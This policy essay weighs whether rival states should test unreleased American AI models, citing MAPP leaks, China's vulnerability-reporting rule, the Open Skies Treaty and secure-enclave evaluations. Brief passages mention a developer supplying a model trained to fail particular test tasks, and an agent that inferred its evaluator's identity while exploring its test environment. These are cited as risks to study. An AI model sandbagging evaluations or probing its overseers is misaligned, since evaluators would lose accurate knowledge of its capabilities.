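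Microsoft (2025) dated the earliest attempted attacks to 7 July. It attributed them to three groups based in China and described two, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, as state actors. The attackers broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons. The Chinese government denied involvement.

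The timing led some experts to suspect a leak. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of software flaws from researchers, argued for this explanation in SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*. The experts who spoke to The Wire China also thought it unusual for several groups to attack at once, just before a fix.

Microsoft investigated the possibility of a leak but said there were "multiple working theories". Most of the known attacks may have come after the fix was public, which would weaken the leak theory. Two security firms, Eye Security and SentinelOne, dated the first wave to 17 July, according to Risky Bulletin's *Three Chinese APTs are behind the recent SharePoint zero-day attacks*. The fix had been public for nine days by then. ProPublica reported that the fix was incomplete and that hackers found a way around it. Anyone could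 have noticed what it missed by studying it, without a leak.

If both accounts are right, a leak might explain the first attempts on 7 July, but the attackers wouldn't have needed one for the larger wave. ProPublica also investigated Microsoft's use of support engineers based in China. That suggests another way information might have escaped, though it isn't evidence that anyone used it.

| | Remote Desktop, 2012 | Exchange, 2021 | SharePoint, 2025 |
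|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to MAPP members | Before 13 March | 23 February, to some members | 24 June, 3 July and 7 July |
| First known attack or attack code | 15 March | 3 January | 7 July |
| Start of the large wave | None reported | 26–27 February | 17 July, according to two firms |
| First fix | 13 March | 2 March | 8 July |
| Evidence of a leak by a member | Microsoft found a breach and expelled a Chinese firm | Similar tools and suspicious timing | Suspicious timing |

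### China's 48-hour rule

In July 2021, three Chinese government bodies published rules on how companies and researchers must handle software flaws. The rules took effect on 1 September, according to Garrigues' *China sets new rules on security vulnerability of network products*. They require flaws to be reported to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. They apply to firms that supply software or network equipment in China, and to others in the country who discover flaws, according to The Strategist's *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first*.

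*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) describes the rule as a way for China to turn software flaws into weapons, although its stated purpose was to improve China's defences. According to The Wire China, Cary's research found that the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, can see whatever companies report. Microsoft noticed that Chinese hackers used more zero-day flaws immediately after the rule took effect. That is consistent with Cary's explanation, but hackers can also find flaws themselves.

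Some companies have another channel to the same ministry through the national database of flaws it runs. The Wire China found that 12 of the 19 Chinese MAPP members were official "technical support units" for the database. Ten were in the top tier, whose members must submit at least 20 flaws a year, including at least three critical ones. In 2017, the security company Recorded Future concluded that the ministry probably passed serious flaws to its hackers and delayed publishing them.

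None of this shows that a MAPP member passed on one of Microsoft's warnings. The reporting rule can't explain the 2012 leak or the Exchange attacks, because it didn't exist yet. It is also debatable whether a company has "discovered" a flaw that Microsoft told it about in confidence. But Microsoft evidently takes the risk seriously, because it now limits what it gives to firms that are legally required to report flaws.

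The rule could matter more in an AI test than it does in MAPP. Suppose a Chinese company tests an American model for 28 days and, on the third day, uses it to find a flaw in a common web server. Because the company found the flaw itself, the rule seems to require it to tell the Chinese government by the fifth day. A confidentiality agreement with the American developer wouldn't remove that duty, and the government would learn of the flaw more than three weeks before the model's release. If the tester were a state institute, it might report the flaw even if no law required it to.

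### Six hours' notice

Microsoft restricted what some members received in July 2025 and announced the change in August. Members in countries where companies must report flaws to the government would no longer receive proof-of-concept code. Instead, they would get a more general written description when Microsoft released the fix, according to the Bloomberg report.

Microsoft later relaxed its rules slightly. It says members legally required to disclose flaws get general information six hours before a fix, still without the code. Other members can get 24 hours' or five days' notice, depending on their record. In June 2026, Microsoft still listed the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and Antiy Labs, a security firm, as members of the programme.

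*Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, said the new limits appeared to confirm that Beijing had been sending MAPP information to its hackers. FDD wanted other American companies to shut Chinese firms out of similar programmes. But the limits are weak evidence of a leak, because Microsoft could have adopted them in response to the reporting rule alone or to public pressure. Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese hacking at ETH Zurich, thought the "unprecedented attention" on China's operations had probably pushed Microsoft to act.

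Some experts would rather keep Chinese firms in the programme. Adam Kozy, who runs a consultancy on Chinese cybersecurity, told The Wire China that their membership helps the United States see what China can do. Chinese users of Microsoft's software also benefit if their security products are ready on the day Microsoft releases a fix. Six hours' notice may be enough for some of that preparation, while leaving an attacker little time to turn a general description into a working attack.

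### Is testing a model like joining MAPP?

A member of the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) may receive the exact details of a dangerous flaw without doing any research. An AI tester has to use the model to find flaws, and the developer can monitor that work, whereas Microsoft can't monitor what members do with the details it emails them. Investigators would also have fewer suspects after a leak from an AI test, since only a few outside organisations normally take part.

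In other ways, sharing a model is more dangerous. A MAPP warning covers flaws that Microsoft is about to fix, so an attacker who receives one has at most a couple of weeks before the fix comes out. A tester may use the model to find flaws that nobody is about to fix, and releasing the model doesn't fix them. A tester could also find many flaws in one session, while MAPP members learn only about the flaws Microsoft chooses to share.

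MAPP is therefore a poor guide to how much a rival would find in a test. It does show that, once such information is shared, contracts don't always keep it secret and a company may struggle to prove who leaked it.

### Russia reads an American program's source code

Source code is the text programmers write, which a computer turns into a working program. Someone who has it can search for deliberate backdoors, and can often find accidental mistakes more easily than with only the finished program. A government that buys foreign software may therefore ask to see the code, but a reviewer who finds a mistake may be tempted to keep it secret.

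Microsoft has let governments inspect its code through its Government Security Program. It gave the Chinese government access in 2003 to reassure officials that Windows was secure, and later set up "transparency centers" in China for the reviews. According to Claims Journal, Microsoft confirmed in 2025 that it had closed the centers and that nobody had visited one since 2019. What China's reviewers learned over those roughly 16 years of some access isn't public.

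A Russian review caused a bigger dispute in 2017. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) had let a Russian company, Echelon, examine the source code of ArcSight, which alerts security staff to signs of a network attack. HPE needed Russian certification to sell the program there. Echelon carried out the review for FSTEC, a Russian defence agency. Echelon was also an official testing laboratory for the FSB, Russia's domestic intelligence service, according to a Reuters investigation in Fortune (2017).

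The Pentagon used ArcSight too, and Senator Jeanne Shaheen called it a significant part of the military's cyber defences in a letter to the defence secretary (Shaheen (2017)). A Russian hacker who knew of a flaw in it might be able to break into a network without triggering an alert. HPE hadn't told the Pentagon agency that runs military networks about the review, and wasn't contractually required to. The agency had not demanded its own review of the source code before buying the program, so a Russian laboratory had apparently examined the code more closely than the agency had.

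Echelon's president, Alexey Markov, told Reuters that he had to report any flaws to the Russian government. But he said he did so only after telling the developer and getting its permission, according to ARN. If Echelon followed that procedure, which outsiders have no good way to check, HPE could fix a flaw before Russia learned of it.

Fortune (2017) reported that the White House had warned American technology companies about such reviews, which Russia had been demanding more often. Alan Paller, founder of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, was less worried. He said an intruder who found a flaw in ArcSight would still have to get past other defences, according to MSSP Alert. Cisco and SAP had also accepted Russian reviews, while Symantec had refused.

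The objections were about what Russia might do with the code, not about an attack traced to the review. That is weaker evidence of harm than the Exchange attacks, but a spy would try to leave no trace. A flaw in source code may also survive for years, so Russia wouldn't have needed to use one quickly.

HPE was already selling ArcSight at the time of the review, so the closer comparison is white-box access to an AI model that customers can already use, not early access. But source code reveals more than a model's weights, because programmers often explain their choices in comments.

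### Britain examines Huawei

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre gave Britain similar access to a Chinese company's products. The centre, in Banbury, Oxfordshire, belongs to an indirect subsidiary of Huawei, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021). Huawei paid for the centre, but independent security experts worked there. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre chaired the oversight board, according to Capacity Media.

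Britain wanted to know whether its telephone and internet companies could use Huawei's equipment safely, so the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) examined it. The centre's Oversight Board concluded that this arrangement had dealt sufficiently with the risks to national security in 2015–16 (HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016)). For 2017–18, the board could offer "only limited assurance" of this, because the centre's work had exposed problems in Huawei's engineering (HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*).

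The next report found more problems. It attributed them to poor basic engineering and security practices and ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause, according to the South China Morning Post. But it added that "a range of actors" could exploit the flaws. In 2020, the board described a flaw of "national significance" in equipment that British networks were already using. It still had no confidence that Huawei could make the improvements it had promised, according to Converge Digest.

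Britain could also have used this knowledge for spying. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. Huawei sold equipment in many countries, so a flaw that the Banbury staff found might have helped GCHQ enter a foreign network. Even if a hacking team learned only which parts of Huawei's software were badly written, it would have known where to look for flaws.

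The board's reports don't show that Britain did this, though a public report would be unlikely to mention it. Britain also had a strong reason to want Huawei to repair the flaws, because British companies used the same equipment. If GCHQ had kept a flaw secret, Chinese or Russian hackers might have found it and used it in Britain. A rival testing an unreleased American model has less reason to want the flaws it finds in software repaired, unless its own networks run that software.

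The centre's experience also shows that evaluators can miss a lot. Its staff had worked with Huawei's products for years, under an arrangement the company paid for, and the board still couldn't give a full assurance. Someone testing an AI model usually has a few weeks at most, though that may be enough to find one valuable flaw.

### Photographs under the Open Skies Treaty

The Open Skies Treaty allowed its members to fly over one another's territory and take photographs. Countries began signing it in 1992, it took effect in 2002, and it eventually had 34 members. By July 2017, Russia had made 66 flights over the United States, and the United States had made 104 over Russia, according to Code and Dagger.

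Members of the Open Skies Treaty had little chance to collect anything in secret. The host country received 72 hours' notice of each flight and had a representative on the aircraft. The photographs were unclassified, and the host and the other members could get copies, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Stay in the Open Skies Treaty…For Now*. The United States could therefore see which places interested Russia and what the cameras had recorded.

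The treaty also limited the cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, while anyone could buy commercial satellite images at 25 centimetres, according to the Stimson Center. A car 4.5 metres long takes up 15 pixels at 30 centimetres per pixel and 18 at 25, so both images show the car but are far too coarse to show its number plate. Negotiators had set the limit to build trust rather than to help spies, according to The Fulcrum.

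### Did the flights help Russian intelligence?

Few people worried in 1992 about what Russia would see, because it already had spy satellites. Woolf (2019), an arms control specialist, told a congressional committee that the concern had been about countries without satellites, and about photographs leaking to groups outside the treaty. She thought the worry about leaks seemed "almost quaint" by 2019 because there were so many commercial satellites in orbit.

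American military officials became more concerned when Russia wanted to replace film with digital cameras. In February 2015, General Vincent Stewart, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that Open Skies was "designed for a different era". He offered to explain his concern in a closed hearing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia's Open Skies Flights Prompt DIA "Concern"* (2015). Russia submitted its technical data for a new digital camera in February 2016. The next month, Stewart said he would "love to deny" Russia the flights (Defense News, 2016).

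Admiral Cecil Haney, a former head of US Strategic Command, thought better cameras would help Russia make up for weaknesses in its own satellites, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). Critics of this view replied that Russia would be using commercially available cameras within the treaty's limits, and that commercial satellites took more detailed pictures.

Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who ran the Navy's nuclear missile programmes, told Congress that, for his forces, the photographs had "only incremental value" beyond Russia's other sources, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

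Haney and Benedict may have disagreed less than it seems, because they made different comparisons. Haney compared the aircraft with Russia's own satellites, while Benedict compared the aircraft's photographs with everything Russia could get. Benedict's comparison is the right one for estimating what the aircraft gave Russia beyond what it could already get, because the weakness of Russia's own satellites hardly mattered if Russia could buy better photographs.

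But a photograph's usefulness depends on more than its resolution. An aircraft can fly below clouds that block a satellite's view, and its crew can plan a route over several sites in one day. A commercial company may also refuse to sell pictures of sensitive places, or may have no recent ones. Stewart may have had a better argument than he could make in public. Still, the public evidence favours the treaty's defenders, because they could point to comparable pictures already on sale.

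The United States withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, and Russia announced in January 2021 that it would leave too. Washington's main complaint was that Russia had broken the treaty by restricting flights over parts of its own territory, so the withdrawals don't settle whether the flights gave a rival an intelligence advantage. According to The Moscow Times (2021), researchers in Hamburg had warned that the American withdrawal would be an important loss for European allies, most of which had no reconnaissance satellites. The countries with the fewest alternatives to the flights had benefited most from them.

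Under Open Skies, the United States learned about Russia from its own flights, but an American developer that admitted Chinese testers might get nothing in return. Whoever obtains a model can also use it to do further work, which isn't possible with a photograph.

### When does a short head start matter?

Open Skies is only a partial precedent for the argument that early access gives away little because the model will be public soon anyway. Its defenders made nearly the same argument, but Russia could buy satellite photographs while the flights were still going on, whereas a rival must wait for a model's release before it can use the public version instead. The comparison works best for findings the rival could get elsewhere at about the same time, such as the strengths and weaknesses of a model barely better than one already on sale, and badly for a model like Mythos Preview, which had no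 equal on general sale when the first outsiders tested it.

A rival gains less from early access if it can already get similar information elsewhere. China has developers a few months behind the frontier, so it would learn less from testing a typical American model than a country without such developers would. For the same reason, Open Skies flights were less useful to Russia, which had its own satellites, than to its smaller neighbours. But if both countries tested a model unusually good at hacking, China would probably gain more from finding new flaws, because it has the skilled hackers to exploit them.

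The MAPP case suggests that a few days can be enough when the information is ready to use. Mass scanning began only three or four days after Microsoft's warning about Exchange. If someone did leak the code, the attackers used it in less time than most pre-release AI tests take. A tester needs longer because they must first find a flaw and build an attack, but a model that is good at both shortens the delay.

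The number of confirmed leaks is a poor measure of the danger. In the three MAPP cases, Microsoft publicly confirmed only one breach by a member, which involved the least harmful flaw. The two later attacks did far more damage, but their origins were harder to establish. Investigators would face the same difficulty if a rival's testers secretly kept a flaw they had found with an American model, because an attack using it would look much like one by someone who had found the flaw independently.

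## Can access be arranged so that a rival learns less?

A host may never discover how a secret got out, so it has to decide beforehand what a rival's testers can take away. Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks of working with a rival on AI safety:

1. The work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones.
2. The rival could gain more than the host, which would shrink the host's lead.
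3. The host could expose secrets about something other than AI, such as how it protects its digital infrastructure.
4. The rival could use the opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in software that both sides use.

Researchers who compared four areas of cooperation judged that rivals would find it easier to work together on verification and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means checking a claim already made. If a developer says it trained a model on a certain dataset, a verifier confirms or refutes that, while an evaluator might try to find out what the training data were. The verifier is therefore less likely to discover anything new. Writing a shared protocol, such as a common format for reporting AI accidents, mostly involves recording what both sides already know.

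Bucknall and colleagues see several ways that joint evaluations between rivals could go wrong, though they don't conclude that rivals should avoid them. One risk concerns elicitation, the methods used to draw out a model's abilities. Telling a model to "think step by step" once made it much better at many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some reasoning models. An evaluator who knows a similar unpublished trick can use it to find a model's upper limit, but a developer who learns it can use it to improve a product.

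A test of hacking ability can also help anyone trying to build a model that breaks into networks, because it shows them whether the latest version is better than the last. RAND adds that a developer could use such a test to train the ability into a model. An automatically graded test would supply hard problems and a program that could check the answers, which is what DeepSeek used to train R1.

Some test questions are themselves sensitive. A government testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon may use classified knowledge to write the questions. A rival who reads them could learn which steps the government's experts consider difficult, even without the answers. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals choose safer subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased statements. That would avoid the problem, but it would leave out the dangers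 governments worry about most.

### What the tester gives away

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that in an ordinary black-box test, the developer can read the tester's questions. So the tester gives away information too. If Chinese testers kept asking an American model about one make of industrial controller, the developer could guess that Beijing was worried about that controller or hoped to attack it. The developer would also see any unpublished elicitation techniques the testers used.

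The developer may promise to keep no logs, but the tester has to trust that promise. Test questions can also end up in a later model's training data by accident, and the test then measures memory instead of ability. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models.

The model can also be a source of leaks. When UK AISI told an AI agent to explore its own test environment, the agent worked out the institute's name, the operator's full name and a timeline of the institute's research.

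A host could also mislead the tester by supplying a weaker model, perhaps one trained to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability. The tester may be able to uncover a crude attempt to hide an ability by fine-tuning the model or trying many prompts. The tester can also repeat the test on the public model after launch. A large jump in the score would be suspicious, though further training after the first test could also explain it.

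A host could openly supply a weaker version, such as one with reduced hacking ability, as Anthropic did for the public when it released Fable 5. The rival would then learn little about hacking, but the test couldn't show how dangerous the full model was.

### Make the testers wait

The host can let defenders use the model first and admit the rival's testers after the defenders have fixed the flaws it finds. American officials gave much the same reason for holding back models in June and September. This withholds the most dangerous thing a tester could take home, a working way into someone else's network.

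The value of delaying testers' access by a month depends on how quickly known flaws are fixed. If 98% of them remain unfixed each week, roughly the rate for Anthropic's open-source reports, about 92% are still open after 30 days. If only half remain unfixed each week, about 5% are. The delay therefore protects companies that fix their own code quickly but does little for volunteer projects. It may also leave testers no time before launch.

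If testing starts only once the model is on general sale, the rival gets no head start, because its testers see what any customer can see. They can still report problems, but too late to persuade the developer to hold the model back.

Testers who wait for the release also lose the safeguards-off version, unless the host offers it to them separately.

### Test under the host's eye

Alternatively, the rival could write the questions and the developer could run them. The rival's staff wouldn't have direct access to the model, so they couldn't use it to search for software flaws or collect outputs beyond those the two sides agreed on.

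Under this arrangement, the tester has to place a lot of trust in the developer. The developer reads every question, and the tester can't be sure that the developer used the right model or reported the answers honestly. Bucknall and colleagues describe research on "verifiable audits", which would let outsiders confirm that reported results are accurate. A fixed list of questions also prevents the tester from following up on surprising results, and such results led Britain's AISI to do its closest manual work.

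The host could instead let the rival's testers use the model themselves in a supervised room or through a closely watched account. Hurel and colleagues list controls that would suit this:

- a computer system from which nobody can export data
- access that covers only the agreed test and expires automatically
- records of every session, which the developer reviews for unusual patterns of queries
- security screening of the testers
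- a contract that bans them from collecting outputs for distillation

Against a state's testers, the technical controls would matter more than the contract.

Such a room would be much better at preventing distillation than at keeping software flaws secret. Nobody can memorise 100,000 exchanges with a model, but a tester could easily remember the name of a program and its faulty function. The host can reduce this risk by allowing attacks only on software written for the test. The tester then learns how good the model is at finding flaws without learning of one in a real product, though the test is less realistic.

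Hurel and colleagues also propose that evaluators tell the developer about any dangerous dual-use capability within a set number of hours. If the deadline were short enough, the developer could learn of a software flaw before China's 48-hour rule required a Chinese tester to report it, but one day's notice is too short to repair much.

Supervision may also make the result less accurate. Testers who know the host is watching have reason to withhold their best elicitation techniques, and would then underestimate what the model can do.

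### Sealed computers

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that evaluations have usually required either the evaluator to give its prompts to the developer or the developer to give its model's weights to the evaluator. A secure enclave is meant to protect both. It encrypts everything a program keeps in a computer's memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it.

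A sealed evaluation works roughly like this:

1. One side starts an enclave, usually in a commercial data centre.
2. The chip signs a hash of the software it is running, using a secret key that depends on numbers the manufacturer built into it. Both sides check the signature and compare the hash with that of the software they agreed to use.
3. The developer uploads the model and the tester uploads the questions, each over an encrypted connection.
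4. Both sides approve the code. The enclave runs the test and sends the result only to whoever they agreed should get it.
5. The enclave shuts down, and the chip destroys the key to its memory.

Developers and testers may want to keep parts of their code secret too. Trask and colleagues let each side hide those parts if software confirms that the hidden code uses only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

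OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has organised two sets of trials. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 rehearsal that used public material in place of secrets. The 2026 trials used a proprietary model and unpublished questions.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| Testers | Britain's AISI | AVERI, a nonprofit auditor, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
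| Model | GPT-2, which anyone can download | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Questions | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Unpublished prompts on weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other harms |
| Main chip | NVIDIA H100 | NVIDIA H100 |

The 2024 test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest agreeing what to run. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) judged that a government body and an AI company had shown they could negotiate and enforce joint control of a test. But the tester could see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

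In 2026 trials of Gemini, the testers couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The encryption slows the chip by less than 5%. The technical report contains no scores for the model, so the trials demonstrate a method but don't show how safe Gemini is. NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and the owners of test data.

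### Would a sealed test work between rivals?

An enclave protects its users only if the chip's manufacturer and the data centre's owner don't conspire against them. In the 2026 trials, Google owned the model, ran the data centre and supplied the service that signed and checked the record of the software. Some of the code was also closed to inspection, because rewriting it from open-source parts would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this. A Chinese institute would have to trust three American companies, Google, Intel and NVIDIA, with its secret questions. It would probably refuse, just as an American developer would refuse to upload its weights to a Chinese data centre.

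*TRUCE* (2024) describes an alternative in which a third party that both sides trust receives the model and the questions, and runs the test without encrypting them. A neutral country could perhaps do this for the United States and China. But the people running the test could copy the weights, which are far more valuable than anything a tester normally gets.

Model size is another obstacle. The H100 in the 2026 trials has 80 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek's V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, would need about 1,600 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, or at least 20 such chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that trustworthy output from one chip may not give auditors enough information about a model that runs on many. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues add that the timing of messages between chips could reveal proprietary information about the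 model.

Even a perfect enclave wouldn't stop the tester from learning what the model can do. AVERI's staff decrypted Gemini's responses and graded them by hand. A rival's staff doing the same would learn as much from each response as in an ordinary black-box test.

Hiding the tester's questions from the host also removes one of the host's best protections, because without logs it couldn't see which software the tester was searching for flaws. A host that let a rival test under these conditions would need the enclave to release only overall scores. The design allows this, but it wasn't tried in the AVERI trial.

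An enclave also can't fully prevent a developer from submitting a weaker model than the one it later sells, because it can show which software ran during the test but not which model will be sold. The developer could publish a hash of the weights at the time of the test and later prove that its commercial service used weights with the same hash. For a closed model, that proof would require another sealed system.

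### Report only pass or fail

The two sides could agree on one question, such as whether a model can complete a certain simulated attack in at least three of ten attempts, and release only the answer. The rival would not learn how the model did it or how close the result was to the threshold.

But a one-word verdict can hide a serious problem with the test. If METR and OpenAI had agreed on a 40-hour limit for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the model would have passed on one of METR's two estimates and failed on the other. A tester who reported only the verdict couldn't explain the discrepancy or help the developer fix it.

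Repeated pass/fail tests can also reveal a model's exact score. Suppose the score is a whole number from 0 to 100, and the rival can choose a new pass mark after each result. It can start at 50, move to 25 or 75 depending on the result, and keep halving the range until it finds the score, which takes at most seven tests. The two sides would therefore have to fix the pass mark and the number of tests in advance.

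### Nuclear locks

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union, its main rival, basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental or rogue Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

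The United States didn't always make the same choice. RAND reports that American officials worried about helping Pakistan because a country with better control over its weapons might keep them readier for use. A lack of earlier contact between experts also made it harder to share with Pakistan and China.

The AI equivalent would be to share a safeguard or a testing method without the model. RAND's main objection is that AI safeguards are harder to separate from capabilities than locks are from bombs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, which can make it more useful as well as safer, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. The same technique can also train a model to promote whatever values its developer prefers, including those of the Chinese Communist Party.

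### Two explosions in 1988

The Joint Verification Experiment gave American and Soviet scientists access to each other's nuclear test sites. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the two governments disagreed about how to measure each other's explosions. They decided to compare their methods by setting off one bomb in each country and having scientists from both sides measure each explosion. The first bomb exploded in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second near Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, that September. The Reagan Library (1988) has the American announcement.

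The visits did produce intelligence. An American participant said in the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* that the Americans had never before seen Soviet yields or geological data. The host also risked embarrassment. Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, worried that the bomb might fizzle in front of seven leading Soviet scientists and cast doubt on the American deterrent, according to Discover's *testing nuclear weapons is more important than ever*.

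Both governments evidently thought the exchange was worth these drawbacks. *Lab-to-Lab* reports that the comparison allowed them to agree on how to verify the treaty, which came into force in 1990. The comparison also gave scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories their first chance to work together, according to *Joint Verification Experiment*.

The United States and China could copy the design without showing each other unreleased models by using two AI models that are already public, one from each country. Each side would test both models with its own methods, and the two would then compare results. They might discover, for instance, that one side's tests missed hacking skills that the other's found.

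The comparison with nuclear testing is limited because the size of an explosion is a single number, while a model can be excellent at one kind of attack and poor at another. The nuclear scientists could also take measurements at the site with their own equipment, but an AI tester who sends questions to a developer's computers has to trust the developer about which model is answering.

### Proposals for the United States and China

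American analysts disagree about how much the United States and China should share. None of the proposals below calls for Chinese testers to examine an unreleased American model.

RAND recommended in January 2025 that the United States engage with China mainly on non-technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting. Its best argument is that discussing these topics is unlikely to improve Chinese models, while regular contact now could make cooperation possible in an emergency. The United States might also learn from China, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. RAND acknowledges that better safety practices could encourage China to use AI in more military systems, where even a safer model might cause a crisis.

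In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings Institution, 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander say they want experts from both governments to exchange ways of testing models for hacking, weapons-related knowledge and dangerous errors, and of reducing those risks. They would keep access to American models off the agenda. They accept that Chinese institutions might find the latest models useful for defence, but agree with the analyst Paul Triolo that giving them access is "politically radioactive" in Washington.

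MacCarthy and Schonander's strongest reason for a modest exchange is that it can continue without concessions from either side. Each government would adopt a safety measure because it thought the measure sensible, so neither would have to check that the other had kept a bargain. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants more from the talks, including agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development. MacCarthy and Schonander think such aims would turn a technical exchange into an arms-control negotiation. Their own proposal carries a risk that Bucknall and colleagues identified, which is that a good test of hacking ability can also help a developer improve that ability.

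*The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, focuses on AI that advises leaders in a crisis. It proposes that the United States and China both commit to testing any system used in nuclear, military or crisis decisions before they deploy it. They would test for faults such as a tendency to recommend escalation, and would not have to share weights, source code or classified data.

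The case for this is that a faulty AI adviser in one country could start a war that harms both. In CSIS's tests, Alibaba's Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45% of the time, and the American models Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so about as often. In crisis scenarios, DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10% of the time. These models are old, so the figures are poor evidence about current ones, but the tests show that a country can find such faults in a rival's public models by itself. It couldn't confirm that the rival had tested its secret military systems, so CSIS's plan would depend on the rival's word.

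MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, proposes a more ambitious arrangement, a common review of models before release. A neutral body would set standards on cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and authorised auditors would certify models against them. The rules would cover all models, including open Chinese ones. Sites such as Hugging Face would have to check that a foreign model was certified before offering it for download.

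MacCarthy argues that without such guarantees each country will end up banning the other's models. American companies would lose cheap Chinese models that many already use. Airbnb, for example, reportedly runs a customer service application on Qwen. Chinese authorities have similar fears and have told users to avoid Anthropic's models, citing flaws that they say allow American surveillance.

The proposal does not specify who the auditors would be. If each country certified its own developers' models, no rival would get early access, but each government would have to trust the other's auditors. If American auditors checked Chinese models themselves, they could download the open ones but would need early access to the closed ones. MacCarthy reported in July that China was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed. Moonshot nevertheless published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.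 If other Chinese developers stop publishing weights, Beijing will have the same reasons to refuse American testers as Washington has to refuse Chinese ones.
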